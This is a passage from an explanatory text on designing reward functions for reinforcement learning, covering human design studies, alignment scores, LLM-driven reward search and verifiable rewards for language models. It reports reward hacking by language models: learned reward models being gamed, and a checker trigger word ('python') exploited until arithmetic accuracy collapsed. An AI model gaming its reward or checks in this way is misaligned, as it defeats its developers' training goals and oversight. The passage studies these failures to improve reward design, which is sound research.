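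Many participants also abandoned a reward that would have worked better than their final one with other algorithms. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 people who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice was valid in the easy layouts. They trained agents on every reward these people had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward beat the final one by a clear margin with at least one of the three algorithms. In the most striking case, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged about 1,000.

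That 68% depends on a lenient test. Participants counted as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the one they chose by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 runs, or 4 extra steps per 200-step run, with any one of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues averaged the scores over all three algorithms, they counted 11 of 24 participants (46%) as overfitting. Neither test used the participant's own algorithm and settings. By the formal definition, an overfitted reward must do better than its rival under the conditions the designer tested, so some of these participants may simply have chosen a worse reward.

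### Rating each situation instead of the whole run

The invalid rewards arose because most participants (83%) chose the four numbers by ranking the situations from best to worst and giving better ones higher numbers. The agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole run, so the time it spends in each situation matters as much as that situation's number. Only 30% of participants mentioned this at any point.

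P23 submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives the agent −0.05 when it is both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is only one of these, and 1 when it is neither. These values rate the four situations sensibly, but they let an agent earn about 0.5 on every step without ever eating, because an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is only hungry.

The alternative is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirsty and walk back. If the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food, it turns around. If it arrives, it eats about ten times before getting thirsty. These meals earn an average of about 0.95 each, because the last one leaves the agent thirsty. The table gives approximate averages for one attempt, ignoring discounting and the end of the run.

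| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving before thirst returns | 73% | 39% |
| Steps hungry only (0.5 each) | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Steps hungry and thirsty (−0.05 each) | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Steps fed (about 0.95 each) | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Total reward | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Total steps | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| **Average reward per step** | **0.62** | **0.39** |
| Average for staying at the water | 0.50 | 0.50 |

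When the food is 3 steps away, the agent earns more reward by making the trips than by staying put, and the reward describes the task correctly. When the food is 9 steps away, the agent earns more by drinking for the rest of the run. By the same arithmetic, the two choices give about equal reward at 5 steps.

P23 could have fixed this by changing one number. If being hungry but not thirsty had earned −0.05 instead of 0.5, staying at the water would have averaged −0.05 per step, less than the roughly 0.18 per step from the 9-step trips. The reward P23 submitted has this flaw even though P23 described it aloud, remarking that with a positive reward for being hungry only, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food".

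P25 made a similar mistake, reasoning that it is better not to be thirsty than not to be hungry, and submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. At 9 steps, the trips average about −0.08 per step under this reward, compared with 0.3 for staying at the water. Drinking is useful as a means to a meal, since a thirsty agent cannot eat, but a learner that maximises return can work this out without a separate reward for drinking.

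Booth and colleagues note that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had seen the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback as they watched. Knowing the theory does not seem to prevent it. All of Booth's participants had studied or worked with reinforcement learning, and most could presumably have written down the formula for the return.

The study covered only one small gridworld, 29 of the 30 participants were students, and an hour is much less time than a researcher would spend on a real project. More time might have exposed some of the bad rewards. But a real project usually needs more than four numbers and may have no task metric, in which case researchers have to use rougher measures. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) had 14 robotics experts revise rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward, so the paper judged their work by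 counting seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the track.

Booth and colleagues, like Knox and colleagues, recommend keeping the reward that defines the problem separate from the one a team tunes. This lets teams compare algorithms fairly, but it would not have helped P23, who made a mistake in translating the task into numbers.

### Checking a reward against ranked runs

A designer could catch such a mistake by comparing the returns of a few recorded runs, as Knox and colleagues did for a car that crashes and a car that stays parked. The comparison requires no training, so it cannot tailor the reward to a particular learner. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns the comparison into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs from best to worst, and a program ranks the same runs by their return under the proposed reward. The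 score is Kendall's correlation between the two rankings.

The driving reward in Knox's slides ranks four options from best to worst: success, risky driving that crashes on one trip in ten, staying parked, and crashing. Most people would rank staying parked above risky driving. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The full formula allows for ties:

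score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. If the driving reward had given parking and risky driving the same return, the score would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. The person does not have to compare every pair.

The score does not change if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number. In tasks without a fixed end, it also stays the same if the designer adds potential-based shaping, provided the runs in each comparison have the same starting conditions. A useful score needs this property because neither change affects which policies are best.

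Because the score compares poor runs as well as good ones, it can reveal a flaw that doesn't show in the best policy. Suppose one agent drinks for all 200 steps of a run. Another is fed for 40 steps, hungry but not thirsty for 60, and both hungry and thirsty for 100. Under P23's reward, the first has an undiscounted return of 100 and the second about 63, though the second is plainly better at the task. The reward ranks the two runs wrongly even when the food is 3 steps away, a distance at which it had passed Booth and colleagues' test.

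The result depends on which runs the person ranks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* sampled equal numbers of poor, middling and good runs from partly trained agents. Across 54 rewards, scores based on 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200 runs, and using 25 runs raised this to 0.93. In a small gridworld, a few well-chosen runs can therefore be a good substitute for a much larger set. But a loophole that appears in none of the ranked runs has no effect on the score. Pan and colleagues' experiments showed that a stronger learner may find behaviour that weaker ones never produced.

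### Does the score help people?

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the alignment score on 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They saw a ranking of 12 runs, presented as a task expert's, with a video of each run. Each person made four choices with only the two rewards, four with the alignment scores added, and four with the scores and a chart comparing the rankings. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better on the task metric, averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings.

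| Information given | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 11 minutes |
| Rewards and score | 93% | 1.96 | 5.6 minutes |
| Rewards, score and chart | 95% | 1.83 | 6.6 minutes |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The time savings also exclude the time an expert would need to rank the runs. When participants saw only the rewards, six of the 11 did no better than guessing, while three others chose correctly every time. Most participants preferred having the chart as well as the score because the chart showed which runs the reward had ranked incorrectly.

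In all 12 pairs, the better reward gave less for being hungry only, the same value that P23 got wrong. Anyone who noticed this pattern could have chosen correctly without a score. Many practitioners still did badly, which supports Booth and colleagues' finding that people rate situations and forget to add up the rewards.

The experiment also gave the score an advantage it would not have in practice. It used the task metric instead of a human expert to rank the runs, and used the same metric to judge which choices were correct. A real expert might be inconsistent or care about something other than the task metric. Choosing between two finished rewards is also much easier than writing one.

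Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of the pairs. After every change to the weights, they all saw each clip's return and could check whether the preferred clip had the higher return. Six also saw the alignment score.

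Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not. Participants who saw the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and results varied widely within each. The five people without the score had a reported average and standard error of 0.20 each, which is possible only if four of their rewards almost never led to a landing on the pad and the fifth almost always did. If one more reward had worked as well as the fifth, the group's average would have doubled.

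Tuning was slow even with the score. Participants who were given the score adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who were not. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that manual design was still too laborious, and then had a program fit the reward to the expert's preferences instead.

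## Letting programs search for the reward

Trial-and-error design is slow for people, but a program can carry out every step of it. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a learning algorithm trains a policy on it, and the language model revises the code after seeing the result. Such a system searches for the reward whose trained policy scores highest on the task metric, as in the formula for the reward design problem. Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of search when they tried 3,240 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, but they first had to decide that a reward would be a list of four numbers, whereas a language model can write any formula that uses the simulator's variables.

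### Eureka

The system that set the pattern is Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. Each run repeated these steps five times:

1. The language model receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the state variables. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors.
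3. The task metric scores the policies, and the program keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. The program sends this reward back to the language model, with a record of how the metric and each term of the reward changed during training. The language model then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task, so one task could require training 400 policies. By comparison, the participants in Booth and colleagues' study each tried about four rewards in the hour they had.

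The record in step 4 is useful because the metric alone doesn't show which part of a reward is failing. If one term stays the same throughout training, for example, the learner is failing to improve it, and the language model's instructions are to rescale, rewrite or drop that term. Without the record, scores on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

Eureka's rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on 24 of the 29 tasks. The result is more impressive because the human rewards came from the researchers who designed the tasks, and the learner's settings suited those rewards. But Eureka chose its rewards by the same metric used in the comparison, while the researchers may have wanted something it doesn't measure, such as smooth movement.

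One of the rewards printed in the paper contains what looks like a mistake. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and whenever the object's turning speed v is above 0.5, the reward loses

0.2 × e^(−5(v − 0.5))

This term is labeled a penalty for angular velocity, so it was presumably meant to discourage fast spinning. But the penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and only 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so above the threshold the agent loses less by spinning faster. Eureka selects rewards by their results, so a term like this can remain as long as the policy scores well. Ma and colleagues present readable code as an advantage over rewards learned from data, but someone still has to read the code to notice a problem like this.

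They also started the search from a human-written reward. On every task they tested this way, the result beat both the human reward and the one Eureka had found from scratch. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that experts choose sensible values for each situation but forget how the rewards add up over a run.

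*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of Eureka in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed a check for coding errors, and the program trained one policy on each for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The program kept the best reward and showed the language model how the values of its terms, such as those for reaching, pressing and centring, had changed during training. The language model then edited that reward.

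All eight rewards came from the same model with the same instructions, so a designer who asks for just one could get either extreme. Some of the difference may also be luck, since each reward was tested with only one policy. When Booth and colleagues retested the best-performing rewards from their own search with many more agents, some no longer came out ahead.

Training a policy to find out whether a reward is bad takes a lot of computation, so some systems screen rewards first. CARD, for example, saves runs from earlier rounds and skips training on a new reward if it fails to rank the successful runs above the failed ones. This check resembles the alignment score for human designers. A very easy test may reject nothing, however. *Bird's-Eye View* checked whether each of about 600 rewards scored an expert policy higher than a random one, and all of them passed.

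### Searching with a tree

Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, argue that this wastes information, because a reward that scores badly now may be a few edits away from a very good one. Their system, RF-Agent, stores every reward it has tried in a tree, with each new reward placed below the one it revises. To decide what to revise next, it starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

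score + λ × (√(2 log(N + 1)/n) + rating)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the best results found on that branch. N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the branch, and the rating is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. Suppose a parent has 8 visits, 6 to branch A and 2 to branch B. The square roots are 0.86 for A and 1.48 for B. If λ is 0.5 and the ratings are equal, RF-Agent chooses B unless A's score is at least 0.31 higher. λ shrinks during the search, so RF-Agent explores at first and later concentrates on branches that have worked well.

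The language model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change the reward's terms, change the terms' weights, borrow parts from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason from the sequence of edits that led to the reward, or write a deliberately different reward.

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and with REvolve, a system that keeps a population of rewards and combines them. Each could try 80 rewards on each of seven robot tasks. The scores are scaled so that using the metric directly as the reward gets 0 and the human-written reward gets 1. The second row is calculated from their individual task results.

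| Average score, with GPT-4o writing the rewards | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tasks | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |
| Without the cabinet task | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.34 |

The averages in the first row depend heavily on one task, opening a cabinet. Agents trained on the metric opened it 4% of the time and agents trained on the human reward 11%, so a difference of 7 percentage points counts as a full point on the scale. RF-Agent's 79% success rate therefore gives a score of (0.79 − 0.04)/0.07 = 10.7. RF-Agent still leads without this task, but by much less.

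### A judge in place of the metric

Eureka and RF-Agent both need a metric to rank their policies. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) rank them with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Their system, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks and trains a policy on each candidate reward. GPT-5 then uses images from the policy's runs to score each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to guide the next revision.

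In one task, a humanoid robot had to stand behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. The instructions RDA generated included placing both hands on the package, but the robot learned to lean on it with its torso. The package still moved towards the target, so a metric based on its position would not have shown the problem. GPT-5 scored the hand contact at 0.5 and described what was wrong. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with the torso or only one hand no longer earned much.

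Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. The table shows how well the policies followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often they completed the task.

| Reward | Tabletop: followed instruction | Tabletop: completed | Humanoid: followed instruction | Humanoid: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written dense reward | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
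| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | Slightly above 42% |
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

RDA's main advantage is on the humanoid tasks, where Eureka often completed the task in the wrong way, for example by throwing the package. On two tasks that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, adding the visual analysis raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82. But GPT-4.1 gave these scores, and no people checked them. A different model guided the search, but both models could miss the same things in a video.

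RDA also still relies partly on a metric. The language model receives the simulator's code for deciding whether the task is complete, along with instructions to give a large bonus for completion. The judge receives the values of the candidate reward's terms alongside the images, so a badly measured term could mislead the judge as well as the learner.

Splitting the task into subtasks can create the usual problems with rewarding progress. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it at the basket, a problem that Lee and colleagues saw consistently and did not solve.

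These searches take a lot of computing time because each candidate reward requires training a policy. RDA trained 20 policies for each tabletop task, which took 20 to 40 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and 40 for each humanoid task, which took 240 to 360 hours. RF-Agent trained 80 policies for each of the seven tasks above and 512 for each of ten harder tasks with two robot hands. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds better rewards without reducing the need for repeated training. Testing fewer candidates saves time but can worsen the result. On the two tasks examined closely for RDA, going from eight candidates per round to one lowered the average success rate from 100% to 20%.

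### Which parts of the search matter

Each of these papers uses its own tasks, learner and language model, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing the methods. It implements 14 published methods as settings of a single program, so methods that share a step run the same code for that step.

The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 tasks and used Claude Opus 5 to write all the rewards. The tasks came from four collections: Meta-World (a robot arm that handles objects), MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies), Assistax (a robot that helps a patient) and HumanoidBench (a walking and crawling humanoid). Five methods trained 40 policies per search, while CARD trained 4.

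REvolve did best on three of the collections and RDA did best on HumanoidBench. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD, with a tenth of the training, predictably did worse than the rest, but by less than that difference suggests. RF-Agent did not repeat its earlier advantage over Eureka. The test was not quite fair, though, because BIRD cut RF-Agent's search from 11 rounds to 5, and a method that learns from a long history may need more rounds to benefit.

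The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding each one to Eureka, RDA or CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the search.

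None of these is advice about how to write a reward. The 26 choices that did not clearly help include showing the language model the simulator's source code, giving it tips on reward design and keeping a population of 16 rewards. Some of them may still be useful, since nine tasks are too few to detect small effects. On the other hand, even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, we would expect about one to look helpful by chance.

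Even repeated revision matters less than the early results suggested. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards beat one round of 32. The BIRD researchers split a total of 16 rewards in different ways, from a single round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, and a single round did worst on the other three. They suggest that later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms.

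Revision also failed to bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the benchmarks. The researchers compared each round's best reward with the supplied one, using a distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Closeness to the supplied reward did not predict the score either, so the searches were finding other rewards that worked with the learner being used.

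The researchers next ran a small search of their own, over methods instead of rewards. They started from RDA, tried 24 variants on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one raised the average success rate by 21 percentage points. This variant, called ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA:

- The language model describes its design in words before writing the code.
- The program judges each policy at its own-reward peak.
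- The judge scores on a continuous scale.
- The judge sees the simulator's state as well as the images.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

A second version, ERA-S, is the same except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own signal instead of the judge's rating.

To rank the methods, the researchers compared their runs in pairs on every task and converted the wins into chess-style ratings. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and the order held when they left out the tasks they had used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. The researchers do not claim that ERA-U beat REvolve, so those two were probably close. Published methods still had the highest average on 7 of the 20 tasks where the methods' results differed.

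This suggests that simple choices and a modest search can work well, and the researchers claim no more than that for the two recipes. They did not test whether the results hold with other language models. They also warn that the models may have seen information about these public benchmarks during training. This is less of a concern for the original Eureka results, because the benchmarks used there were released around or after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff.

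### What the search still needs from the designer

A designer with a simulator, a reliable metric and enough computing power now has a systematic way to turn the metric into a reward. This is an advance because using the metric directly as the reward often fails. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot should run as fast as possible. Agents rewarded with the metric itself reached a speed of 0.14, compared with 6.75 with the human-designed reward and 7.10 with RF-Agent's.

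But someone has to turn the task into a metric before the search can begin, and the search then optimizes that metric harder than one person with a few attempts would. When searching for new rewards on three of BIRD's four collections, the methods with access to the benchmark's signal ranked candidates by their return under the supplied reward, which the benchmark's makers had written by hand.

To see whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the *Bird's-Eye View* researchers rated 257 video clips for how fully the policy completed its task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

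| Collection | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark because the arm seemed to be in the right place and the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. On HumanoidBench, they gave lower ratings because the supplied reward function gives credit for moving forward while upright, even when the result doesn't look like walking. A judge with more information would help on Assistax, but HumanoidBench needs a better metric.

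In the HumanoidBench clips, all nine high-scoring policies for walking and crawling were rated unnatural. On Assistax, a policy for scratching an itch scored well under the supplied reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point. That force is about the weight of 300 kilograms, enough to cause severe pain.

The ratings came from two people who both worked on the project, so they are weak evidence of what people want in general. The raters agreed fairly well on whether a task was complete (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether the robot had done it naturally (0.54). Still, few people would want a robot to scratch them with that much force, so the main finding does not depend on fine distinctions in the ratings.

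A judge that replaces the metric can rank policies less reliably as the search finds better ones. Claude Opus 5, the judge in BIRD, was about as accurate as the human raters on poor and middling policies, but its average error almost doubled on the best policies, to about 0.42 on the same scale from 0 to 1. ERA-U's second place shows that such a judge can still guide a search well, at least as measured by the benchmark scores.

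A judge also depends on the task description in a way that a metric does not. Two of the official descriptions that Ma and colleagues gave to GPT-4 contradict the names of their tasks. The description for DoorCloseInward is of opening a closed door, and the one for DoorOpenInward is of closing an open door. The metrics for these tasks appear to follow the names, so Eureka could discard rewards that produced the described behavior, while a judge that had only the description would have kept them.

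People can supply some of what the metric leaves out. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what to correct, and Eureka used those comments to revise the reward. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower but more steadily than the one Eureka had trained for speed alone, and most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

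### Learning a reward from people

Designers can also avoid writing a reward by having a program learn one from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program looks for a reward under which an expert's demonstrations earn a high return. In preference-based methods, people watch pairs of runs and choose the better one. The program usually models the probability that they choose run A over run B as 1/(1 + e^(G_B − G_A)), where G_A and G_B are the returns of the two runs. A run with a return of 3 would then be chosen over one with a return of 2 about 73% of the time. The program adjusts the reward, often a neural network, until these probabilities fit people's choices. A person can compare two runs without being able to do the task. But both approaches need enough demonstrations or comparisons to cover the behaviour that matters, and expert demonstrations are expensive to collect.

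The data may also fit many different rewards. For instance, a reward of 0 everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, so the program needs further assumptions to choose a useful reward. If one assumption is that the expert was nearly perfect, the program will treat the expert's mistakes as part of the goal. People who compare videos cannot penalise what the videos do not show, such as the force on a patient's arm. A learned reward can also favour something irrelevant that happened to accompany good behaviour in the data, and a stronger learner may then exploit this. Lee and colleagues point out that large reward models take a lot of computation to run in simulators that train many agents in parallel, and are hard to correct once they go wrong. If a written reward favours the wrong thing, the designer can change the line responsible, but a neural network has no such line, so the designer usually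 has to collect more data and retrain it.

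## Hand-written rewards for training language models

Language models also learn from hand-written rewards. When the task is a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a short program can check the result, so developers don't have to train a neural network to predict what people will like. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that developers now use it to train most open reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

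The policy is the language model. The state is the question plus the text generated so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes once, after the last token. This sparse reward can work because the model has already learned a lot from text and solves some of the problems before reinforcement learning starts.

Many of these systems use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares a model's responses to the same question with each other. If a response earns reward r, its advantage is

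A = (r − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

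Practitioners have no general recipe for the reward here either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, treats reward design as a craft and collects lessons from separate projects on mathematics, search, software and other tasks. Four simple parts are common:

| Part of the reward | What it reads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The final answer, compared with a key | Faulty reasoning, and correct answers in an unexpected form |
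| Unit tests | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Format rule | Whether certain tags are in place | The text between the tags |
| Length penalty | The number of tokens | Whether the tokens helped |

An answer checker also rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer the model knows. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it does not know. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a remedy in which the model also states its confidence, q, and the reward depends on how well q matches the result. One suitable rule subtracts (q − 1)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. Under this rule, the same model loses 0.16 on average if it states 20% confidence and 0.65 if it states 90%.

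### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such reward, used to train a first model called R1-Zero. The reward is the sum of an accuracy term and a format term, weighted equally. On mathematics problems, the accuracy term is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The format term rewards the model for putting its working between two tags. The reward does not depend on what the working contains, because DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

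If the correctness and format terms are each worth 1, a wrong answer that uses the tags gets the same reward as a correct answer that doesn't. This probably does little harm, since the format is easy to learn. Once all the responses to a question use the tags, the format term adds the same amount to each and cancels out when they are compared.

With this reward, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a US high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, although no term rewarded length.

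The choice of reward limited what the model could practise. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. The original tests for many of its programming problems were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then selected tests that caught incorrect submissions. Knox and colleagues similarly check a reward against behaviour whose quality people already know when they compare a crashing car with a parked one.

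DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen language models hack them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates training. It did use learned models to reward helpfulness and harmlessness in the final model, R1, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contest problems.

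R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its working. When training R1, DeepSeek therefore added a third term, the share of words in the working that are in the target language. This term has full weight, so raising the share from 80% to 100% adds as much reward as raising the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. DeepSeek tested the term on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the term, the mixing got worse as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics results were about the same and coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the term because it makes the output easier for people to read. R1 is nearly a hundred times larger than the test model, so the effect on R1 could be different.

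A reward that suits a very large model may not suit a small one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to look up documents and answer questions. It compared a reward for exact matches with two rewards that also gave partial credit for overlapping words. The exact-match reward did worst with every random seed, even when the models were scored by exact matches. As in Hungry Thirsty, the metric was not the best reward for a weak learner. A likely reason is that a small model often gets every answer in a group wrong, and the exact-match reward then gives it nothing to learn from, though the paper does not establish this.

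### What a longer answer is worth

Tokens cost money and time, so many designers subtract a penalty for length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each 1,000 tokens costs c. On one problem, a short attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, and an attempt with 5,000 more tokens succeeds with probability 0.7. The longer attempt adds 0.1 to the expected reward and costs 5c, so it pays only if c is below 0.02. The limit is different for other problems:

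| Problem | Short attempt succeeds | Longer attempt succeeds | Longer attempt pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 96% | 0.002 |
| Medium | 60% | 70% | 0.02 |
| Hard | 5% | 10% | 0.01 |

A designer who knows how many tokens a correct answer is worth can use one c for every problem and accept some lost accuracy. But designers often want shorter responses with no loss of accuracy. In this example, a single c achieves that only if it is below 0.002, even though a much larger c would not reduce accuracy on the medium problem.

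GRPO complicates the choice of c because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question. When every response to a question is correct, the rewards differ only through length, and c cancels out. Four correct responses of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens have advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether c is 0.02 or 0.0002. The same happens when every response is wrong, so if the penalty also applies to wrong answers, the model learns to write short responses to the problems it most often gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

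Some teams adjust the length penalty to the difficulty of the problem. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) penalizes each token more on questions the model usually gets right and very little on those it usually gets wrong. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then used about half as many tokens without a significant drop in performance. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by sᵞ, where s is the share of correct responses in the group and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, correct answers to a question the model solves 14 times out of 16 receive 88% of the full penalty, and correct answers to one it solves twice receive 13%. Reducing the penalty on hard problems makes sense if they benefit most from longer reasoning. But a problem can also be hard because the model lacks some fact, in which case extra tokens are barely penalized even though they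 hardly help.

A length penalty can also start too early. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that a fixed penalty makes a model shorten its reasoning while its accuracy is still improving. It proposes rewarding length at first and penalising it only once accuracy has levelled off. Knox and colleagues suggested a similar approach for self-driving cars, with a crash penalty that grows as the car improves.

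*StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured the trade-off between response length and accuracy in models that reason before making a decision. With no length penalty, accuracy on its main test was 61.7%, but about a third of the responses reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing. When the penalty started at 3,072 tokens, only about a tenth failed to finish. Starting it at 512 tokens roughly halved reasoning length but lowered accuracy to 52.9%.

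A length penalty may not need a complicated formula. *DLER* (2025) used the simplest one, which gives no reward to any response above a fixed length. Combined with several other changes to the training method, this penalty shortened the model's reasoning by up to 70% without reducing accuracy. Some failures blamed on length penalties may therefore come from other parts of the training method.

### When the checker is wrong

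A "verifiable" reward can still be wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that an answer checker is only a program that extracts a piece of text, tidies it and compares it with a reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a checker that rejected 0.028672 because the answer key listed the same number as 448/15625. On 500 problems, this kind of checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including an empty answer box.

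Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, both at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

As long as J is positive, correct answers still earn more on average, and the model should learn, though more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. The model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate. But a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

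Errors that the model can trigger are far more dangerous. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The model's success rate on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Designers can't distinguish these cases by the average error rate alone, so they also need to know what triggers each error and whether the model can produce that trigger.

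### Faulty tests for code

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro and found that tests written for real software can make both kinds of error. In this benchmark, a model has to write features taken from the history of software projects. It passes a task if its code passes the new tests without breaking anything that worked before.

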